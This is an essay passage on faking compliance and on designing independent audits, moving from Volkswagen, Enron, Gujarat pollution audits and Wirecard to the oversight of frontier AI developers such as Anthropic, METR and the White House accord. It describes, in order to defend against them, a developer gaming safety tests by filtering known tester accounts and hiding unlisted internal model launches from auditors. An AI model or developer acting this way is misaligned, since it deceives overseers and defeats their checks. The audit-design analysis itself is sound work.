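An organisation can fake compliance without altering test results if its product detects the test and behaves differently during it. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that did this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how it worked. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it ran the emission controls well enough to pass. On the road it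 cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. In 2014 the engineers made detection more reliable by having the software also check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The company told regulators and customers that this update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

Measuring the same cars in the laboratory and on the road exposed the difference. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and hills. They had first checked each car and found no fault codes. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, also went through the standard test at a state laboratory.

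| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C (another maker) | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route | Not tested |

The road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions. Emissions on the road should therefore have been lower, if anything. Car B also met the limit on the road when it cruised at a steady speed on flat ground, so its equipment could work outside a laboratory. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

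Some difference between road and laboratory emissions is normal. In WVUToday's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), about later tests of Fiat Chrysler vehicles, Carder said that a gap of three to four times, averaged over a trip, would not surprise him, but that a factor of 20 would indicate a different strategy for controlling emissions.

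A different emission-control strategy may still be lawful. According to the plea agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice, manufacturers could install devices that reduced emission controls in some conditions, for example to protect the vehicle from damage, if they described and justified each one to the regulator. Carder's team could measure exhaust emissions but did not know what manufacturers and regulators had agreed.

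Volkswagen exploited that uncertainty. For more than 18 months, its staff gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems, while the regulators asked more and more specific questions and tested the cars themselves. The company eventually agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, to importing the cars using false statements, and to obstructing justice by destroying documents. A civil settlement required it to test its vehicles with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

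An organisation can fake compliance by behaving better when it knows it is being tested. To detect this, a checker has to remove whatever identifies the test. For example, an AI developer could apply stricter filters to accounts that it knows belong to safety testers. The testers could send the same harmful requests from their own accounts and from ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot link to them. If the refusal rates differ, the testers should ask the developer why before alleging deceit, because developers often release an update to some customers before others.

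### Moving the activity outside the rule

A rule applies to a defined thing, such as a company or a model, and an organisation can comply with the rule by moving the forbidden activity outside it. The American energy company Enron did this with debt and losses before it collapsed in 2001. Accounting practice at the time let a company leave a separate entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in at least 3% of its capital, with that money truly at risk.

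Three of Enron's directors, Powers, Troubh and Winokur, investigated these entities and published their *Report of Investigation* in 2002. One entity, Chewco, bought an outside investor's half of a partnership that Enron had kept off its books. An Enron employee ran Chewco, and cash from the partnership itself secured $6.6 million of the supposedly independent money, which meant that much of that money was never at risk. When Enron later brought Chewco and the partnership into its accounts, its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 fell by a total of $405 million and its reported debt for 1997 rose by $711 million.

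Near the end of two reporting periods in 1999, Enron also sold interests in seven assets to partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. It later bought back five of them, some within months. The partnerships made a profit on every deal, even when the asset appeared to have lost value. Real buyers usually keep what they buy, and they lose money on some deals.

Companies routinely set up separate entities to finance a building or share the risk of a project, so the existence of one is not suspicious in itself. A disorganised company may also lose track of what its subsidiaries do, but confusion would not explain why assets left just before the accounts closed and came back afterwards. Reviewers can check for this by following transactions past the reporting date and asking who would bear a loss.

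A developer that had promised not to use a new model internally could license it to a partner firm and buy the partner's output. The example pledge rules this out by covering everyone "inside or outside the company". To enforce that wording, a checker would start from the copies of the model and the computers that run it and trace who uses them, rather than work from the developer's staff list.

### Offering a choice that does nothing

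When an organisation promises to leave a decision to someone else, it can fake compliance by ignoring what that person decides. A reporting hotline that nobody answers is one example. Cookie notices, which ask website visitors whether they accept tracking, are easier to study in bulk because a program can click "refuse" on hundreds of sites and record what each site does next.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports a test in which a program accepted or refused cookies on websites. Sites with a cookie notice sent an average of 43.4 requests to tracking companies before the program made a choice. The average was 218.5 after it accepted and 44.5 after it refused. Of the 602 sites where the program managed to refuse, 62% sent more tracking requests afterwards than before.

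The averages suggest that refusal was more useful than that 62% makes it sound, because it prevented most of the extra tracking that acceptance would have allowed. It did not undo the tracking that had started before the visitor had any choice. The percentage also counts a site that went from 43 requests to 44 the same as one that went from 43 to 200. A page that is still loading may send a few more requests whatever the visitor clicks, so a good test needs a comparison visit of the same length in which nobody clicks anything.

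Sites can also leave this trace unintentionally. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a site typically contacts advertising companies as usual, attaches a marker saying that the visitor has opted out, and relies on those companies to discard the data. The site may pass on the refusal faithfully without its operator knowing whether the companies respected it. The visitor's data still leaves the site, so this is a means–ends gap even when every site follows the procedure.

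Tracking after a refusal can also come from cookies already in the visitor's browser. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) tested the 20,000 most popular websites, accepting cookies on the first half and refusing them on the second. On the sites where cookies were refused, the browser still sent trackers the cookies it had picked up on the first half, even before the researchers responded to the notice. To judge one site, a checker should therefore start with a clean browser. A used browser is still worth testing because it is closer to what real visitors experience.

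### Deciding that the rule does not apply

An organisation that decides for itself whether a rule covers it may be able to avoid the rule without changing what it does. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider has no way of knowing whether that is true.

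In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no audit might have no tool, might have a tool outside the rules, or might be ignoring its duty, so the paper did not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. It calls this uncertain status "null compliance".

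Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected people from the less favoured group at more than 80% of the rate for the most favoured one. A common rule of thumb treats a lower ratio as a warning of discrimination. Most of the tools may be fair, but the results would look the same if employers with worse figures had decided that the law did not apply to them after all and published nothing.

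The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also received only two complaints in about two years, but when the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls never reached the department. A low count of complaints or violations was therefore weak evidence of how employers were behaving.

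xAI made a similar argument when it said that its honesty threshold did not apply to a coding model, although it at least did so in public, where others could dispute it. Employers in New York do not have to explain why they think a tool falls outside the law. A better rule would make every organisation list the systems it uses and give a reason for each one it considers exempt. A checker could then take a sample of the exemptions and ask the staff who use those systems what they do with the output.

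### Traces that honest organisations also leave

Most of these traces also appear in organisations that are honest but badly run. A buyback can lapse because nobody was responsible for it. Marketing staff can boast about AI without asking the engineers, a web developer can connect the "refuse" button wrongly, and a personnel department may never have heard of Local Law 144. Incompetence is much less likely to explain software that responds to the steering wheel, or assets that go to a friendly buyer just before the accounts close and then return, because someone had to design those arrangements.

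It also helps to check whom the mistakes favour. A muddled organisation should make some errors that hurt it, such as recording a pass as a fail. This is only a rough guide, because even honest staff tend to investigate failed tests and accept passed ones, so more of the errors that favour the organisation go uncorrected.

| Method | Trace | How an honest organisation could leave it | Check that finds it |
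|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing without acting | Little of the promised amount done, year after year | Changed circumstances, or nobody in charge | Divide what the organisation did by what it promised, and date its excuses |
| Talking beyond the activity | More talk than patents or other output would predict | Bought-in or secret technology, or careless marketing | Compare the claims with a separate measure of activity, over at least two years |
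| Managing results to a threshold | Too few narrow fails and too many narrow passes | Real improvement after a first failure | Compare neighbouring bands, then read the full log of tests |
| Behaving well only under test | Much better results in official tests than in ordinary use | Harder conditions in ordinary use, or a staggered update | Repeat the test in ordinary use, without signs that it is a test |
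| Moving activity outside the rule | Assets that return after the reporting date, and outside partners who never lose | Ordinary project finance explains the separate entity, but hardly the returns | Follow transactions past the reporting date and ask who bears the losses |
| Offering a choice that does nothing | Much the same conduct whatever the person chose | Faulty set-up, or suppliers that ignore the choice | Accept, refuse and do nothing, each time from a clean start |
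| Deciding that the rule does not apply | Few filings, and almost no bad results among them | No covered system, or ignorance of the rule | Require a reason for every exemption and investigate a sample |

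## Choosing who checks and who pays them

The organisation being checked usually chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies commonly work on these terms, as do many food and timber inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). An auditor that reports a serious failing may lose the client and put off others. The arrangement also rewards auditors for doing little work, because measurements cost money and a client that expects a good report regardless has no use for them.

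Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model's safeguards are borderline, and each of five auditors, judging independently, has a 30% chance of passing them. An auditor drawn at random will pass them 30% of the time. A developer that sounds out all five in private has an 83% chance of finding at least one that would pass them, and can then hire that auditor. Outsiders can detect this "opinion shopping" only if auditors have to disclose who approached them.

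A big auditor depends less on any single client, but this gives its independence only limited protection. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen still approved the accounts. Enron mattered much more to the Houston office that handled them. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

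### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors would report more honestly under different terms comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

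Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. This was despite the many safeguards in the rules. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

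Audit prices also showed that many auditors couldn't have been taking all the measurements they reported. Plants under the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300.

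The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new terms and left 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
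- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even if each reading has only a 20% chance of being re-measured, an auditor that cheats regularly will probably have a false reading checked. If the colleges chose each reading independently, an auditor that invented ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one re-measured.

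Under the old terms, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new terms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although the experiment hadn't changed the pollution rules. On a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

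Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants on the new terms. The new terms therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, so such cleaning up does not explain the result either.

Higher pay alone is not a convincing explanation either. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the average price, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor that had been inventing readings could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent them.

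The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, and without an adequate fee, an assigned auditor couldn't afford to measure anything. They also found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

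The new terms did not solve the problem of missing audits, which honest auditors cannot fix. About three in ten plants submitted no audit at all, and the share was similar in both groups.

In 2015 the Gujarat Pollution Control Board reformed the system and began assigning auditors to plants at random. The experiment does not show what random assignment would achieve without central payment, adequate fees and re-measurement, so judging the reform requires knowing how far the board adopted those measures too.

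### Factory inspectors and accountants

The Gujarat evidence covers one kind of audit in one state, but audits of working conditions in factories give similar results. Big brands commission these audits to find out whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay staff. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of them. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when they had visited the factory before, and when their team had less training or experience.

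Nobody assigned payment at random in that study, so some of the difference could reflect real differences between the factories. A supplier that volunteers to pay for an audit may run a better factory, and a buyer may prefer to spend its money on factories it distrusts. The Gujarat experiment rules out that explanation for its own plants, which makes it more plausible that payment also biased some of the factory audits.

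In American financial auditing, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected samples of the auditors' work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the Act.

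The inspections seem to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with those whose governments refused them. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux did not find these differences before the inspections began, so long-standing differences between the countries are unlikely to explain them.

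*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines how auditors responded to PCAOB criticism. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions about clients' controls, and audit fees rose. More of those opinions went to clients whose accounts did contain errors, which suggests better detection and not just greater caution.

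Neither study measured the truth as directly as the colleges in Gujarat did. An auditor's warning that a client might fail is only a rough sign of a good audit, because a nervous auditor could issue too many warnings. Inspection also depends on keeping the sample secret. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to improve the paperwork for those audits.

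### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

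The accord set out four commitments without dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Commitment in the accord | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
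| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. As Stan reported on 6 December, the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. Under these deadlines, the auditor could also arrive a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against.

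The auditor's task is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could monitor model safety by testing finished models, without looking at who overrode a control during training.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

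Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, and she recommends minimum qualifications for auditors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm would probably gain from both, so her recommendations deserve careful examination. But this hardly affects her description of the accord, which anyone can check by reading two pages.

### How Anthropic chooses its reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out more detailed terms than the accord. Anthropic still listed the version in force since 8 July 2026 as current on 2 December. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining its decisions about them.

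An outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. The public version is significantly redacted if a reader could not meaningfully judge from it whether the report's conclusions were right.

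Under this rule, a nearly complete report on a highly capable model needs no appointed reviewer. That is defensible, since any expert could read the report and criticise it. The rule also lets a heavily redacted report on a slightly less capable model go unreviewed, which is harder to defend because nobody outside the organisation could assess it.

People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold. The company judges its models' capabilities. Its chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust judges the redactions. The trust, a separate body with a role in appointing directors, can also demand a review of any Risk Report. The power to demand a review is the strongest part of the arrangement, because management cannot block it through its judgement of a model's capabilities.

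Anthropic selects the reviewers itself, after consulting the board and with the trust's approval. The policy bars reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and their managers from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and managers also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. For example, they should not come from a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. On a literal reading, an evaluator that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would still qualify. The terms for external review don't specify who pays.

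Apart from these reviews, Anthropic promises to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could find a policy–practice gap, but it would probably miss a means–ends gap because, under the policy, it will not focus on "substantive outcomes".

| Term | Gujarat experiment | White House accord | Anthropic's policy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
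| Who chooses the checker | Researchers, at random | The company | The company, with the trust's approval |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Not specified, though the company does the hiring | Not specified |
| Who checks the checker | Engineering colleges, without notice | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher fee in the second year | None | None |

### What reviewers have done so far

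Reviewers chosen by a developer sometimes criticise it in public. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and it gave METR private material to help it review that part of the report. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It found that a staff survey central to the argument was too small and too coarse to be very informative, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

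The disagreement over the next report was more relevant to when outside review is required. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a model is "highly capable", which determines whether outside review is compulsory.

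These reviews are evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings. They don't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withhold a profitable model, because in both cases it accepted that the risk was low.

METR had begun working more closely with Anthropic before the second review came out. In October Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. SE Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it was not, because METR had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that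 also hosts some of those employees.

The criticism about social ties is well founded. Anthropic's rules cover relatives, partners and housemates but not friends or people who share an office building. The findings on factory audits also suggest that familiarity alone can make auditors report less, and evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months will get to know them well. But what METR published in May shows that honest reports are still possible despite such ties. In Gujarat, too, auditors with ordinary commercial ties to plants became much more truthful when their terms changed.

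A reviewer that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. If the developer can end the arrangement at will, the reviewer risks losing its source of information, and probably some of its standing, each time it publishes something damaging.

Payment is also an obvious problem in one of Anthropic's arrangements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic would be paying Accenture and that the announcement itself described pooled or government funding as better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that, to be independent, evaluators should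 hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but Andersen was also large enough to survive without Enron's. Accenture also earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers believing that AI models are safe.

### Better terms for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes rules that would address several of these problems. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes levels of assurance, so that readers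 know how much the auditors accepted without verifying it.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking the auditors through an accreditation programme and a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AI auditing would then resemble American accounting more than the Gujarat experiment, because developers could still choose their auditors. The accounting studies suggest that such an overseer would help, but they can't show whether it would help as much as taking that choice away from developers.

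Many of the people who call for more auditing would benefit from it. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate models, and of UL Solutions, a certification company, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside developers and adds that Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive has a different interest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic has already taken on some of that cost, and a law would impose it on competitors.

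The example pledge has a gap here too. It gives the head of an outside team the power to pass or fail the model, but doesn't stop the developer from choosing a lenient team. These terms, adapted from Gujarat, would make that much harder:

| Question | Added wording |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the team? | A body that the developer does not control draws the team by lot from a published list. The developer may object only by showing a conflict of interest. |
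| Who pays? | The developer pays a fixed fee to that body before the draw. The team receives it whether the model passes or fails. |
| Who checks the team? | A second team repeats a random 20 of the 100 harmful requests on the same version of the model. The first team does not know in advance which ones. |
| Can the developer dismiss the team? | Not before the team has published its result. |

The fee should be public, because too low a price can expose a fake audit, as it did in Gujarat. The pledge calls for 300 hours of testing. If a team charged $12,000, it would be working for $40 an hour, and that rate alone would give readers reason to doubt that specialists had put in the time.

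### When there are too few auditors

Developers can reply that there aren't enough auditors to meet these terms. Anthropic's policy says that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing Risk Reports and calls its own approach an experiment. Strict rules could make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer, and a cooling-off period would exclude some of them.

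The shortage of specialists affects some checks more than others. Few people have the expertise to find out whether a safeguard can be defeated, but ordinary auditing firms have many people who know how to test records, and with access to the logs they could find out whether an engineer used a model before the pass date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do themselves. The specialists could then concentrate on testing models.

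Better terms may also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, more firms volunteered for the new system than it could take, partly because it paid adequately. Those firms were already certified, but AI evaluators may need years of training and could often earn more working for a developer. Higher fees would therefore increase the supply of evaluators slowly.

Some of the Gujarat terms would work even with few qualified teams. If there were only three, choosing one by lot would still prevent a developer from replacing a strict team with a lenient one. The second team, which rechecks the results, can come from outside this group. The engineering colleges that re-measured pollution in Gujarat were not eligible to audit the plants, so they weren't competing for the plants' business. University laboratories or government institutes could do the same for AI.

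Sometimes the only competent reviewer will have a conflict of interest. Its report is still worth having, but a favourable finding should count for less. Suppose any competent reviewer would pass every safe model, an independent one would pass 10% of unsafe models, and a conflicted one would pass 60%. Someone who was 50% confident that a model was safe should become 91% confident if the independent reviewer passed it, but only 63% confident if the conflicted one did. A fail from either would mean the model was unsafe. For the same reason, METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence in May is more persuasive to a sceptic than its agreement that the risk was low.

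## Deciding what the checker may see

An outside team drawn by lot and paid a fixed fee can still clear a developer that broke its pledge if the developer shows the team only some of the records. How well a developer can be audited depends largely on choices made before the audit starts about which records, systems and staff the checker may access, and when.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a report Anthropic wrote about itself. Reviewers with no other records can find weak reasoning in a report, but they can't discover that a figure is false unless it contradicts something else they know.

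For systems, the decision is how much access to give the checker. A checker who can only send requests and read replies may see a refusal without knowing whether it came from the model or a separate filter. Being able to switch the filter off would let the checker find out.

Access to staff may come with limits on what the checker can repeat. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo Research is assessing models inside OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

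Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise during training or internal use. The example pledge forbids internal use from the day training ends. An auditor who arrives in the week of release has missed the whole period in which engineers could have broken the pledge, and must rely on whatever records survive.

### Get evidence from its source

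In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. Wirecard had said trustees held the money at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the documents bearing their names were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that month that, from 2016 to 2018, EY did not check directly with the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep up to €1 billion. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

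Asking the bank to confirm a balance is a basic audit procedure. The auditor sends the request and receives the reply directly, so the client never handles either. Comparing the screenshots with Wirecard's accounts would have revealed nothing, because a company that invents a balance can make the two match.

If a developer exports its access log to a spreadsheet and emails it to the auditor, it can alter the log first. The auditor should instead read the log on the system that produced it, or use the copy that an outside custodian received each day. Often no outsider has an independent record of how the model was used, because the developer runs the model, records its use and stores the records. But a few outsiders have other evidence. A cloud provider knows how much computing power it supplied, and a partner firm knows when it first received the model.

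### Look for what is missing

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it where Iraq said it was. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and in 1991 they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

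The earlier inspectors had done their job by verifying that declared material stayed where it should. Their findings were evidence of *correctness*, meaning that the records shown to them were accurate, but people also took the findings as evidence of completeness.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can accept on top of ordinary inspections. A state that accepts it must declare more of its activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take swabs, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

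The IAEA words its conclusions to match the access it has. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It will say this of *all* nuclear material only if the state also has an Additional Protocol in force and the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity in a wider evaluation.

To test whether a developer's list of model launches is correct, an auditor picks launches from the list and looks for evidence of them. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting with evidence from outside the list, such as jobs on the cloud provider's bill or code that engineers wrote with a model's help, and checking whether each item leads back to a listed launch.

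### What a sample can find

Suppose a developer launched models internally 200 times in a year, and four of those launches broke the example pledge. An auditor picks 20 launches at random from the full list and examines each one thoroughly. The chance that the sample misses all four breaches is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197, or about 65%, so the auditor has about a 35% chance of finding at least one.

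| Launches examined | Chance of finding a breach if there are four | If there is only one | If the four are not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| 60 | 76% | 30% | 0% |
| 105 | 95% | 53% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A clean sample does not prove that there were no breaches. If there were eight, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. An audit report should give the size of the sample and of the list it was drawn from, so that readers can do this calculation.

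Auditors are more likely to find a breach if they look where one is most likely. If 50 of the 200 launches took place in the month before a rival's release, and all four breaches were among them, 20 checks drawn from those 50 would find at least one breach about 88% of the time. The same 20 checks would find nothing if the breaches had all happened in other months, so a sensible auditor also keeps some checks for the rest of the year.

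Checking a larger sample of the list cannot reveal launches that the developer left off it. One remedy is to compare the computing power the developer bought with the amount its listed work used. If the cloud provider billed for 10 million chip-hours and the listed work used 9.4 million, the developer has to explain the other 600,000. This works best for large training runs. A few engineers using a finished model might need so little computing power that it falls within the rounding error. Brundage and colleagues give two smaller examples: switching off a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers partly for this reason.

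### A narrow scope can produce a clean report

Facebook's privacy assessments show how an auditor can answer its question properly and still leave readers with the wrong impression. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that, in the two years to February 2017, Facebook's controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy.

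In December 2015, in the middle of that period, Facebook had learned that a researcher had passed user data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The scandal became widely known in March 2018, and Facebook then estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

PwC had assessed Facebook's controls against management's own description of the privacy programme. The means–ends gap appears here too, because a company can operate every control on its list while outside developers misuse the data it has let them collect.

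In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order on Facebook. The order requires assessors to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and forbids them to rely primarily on management's assertions.

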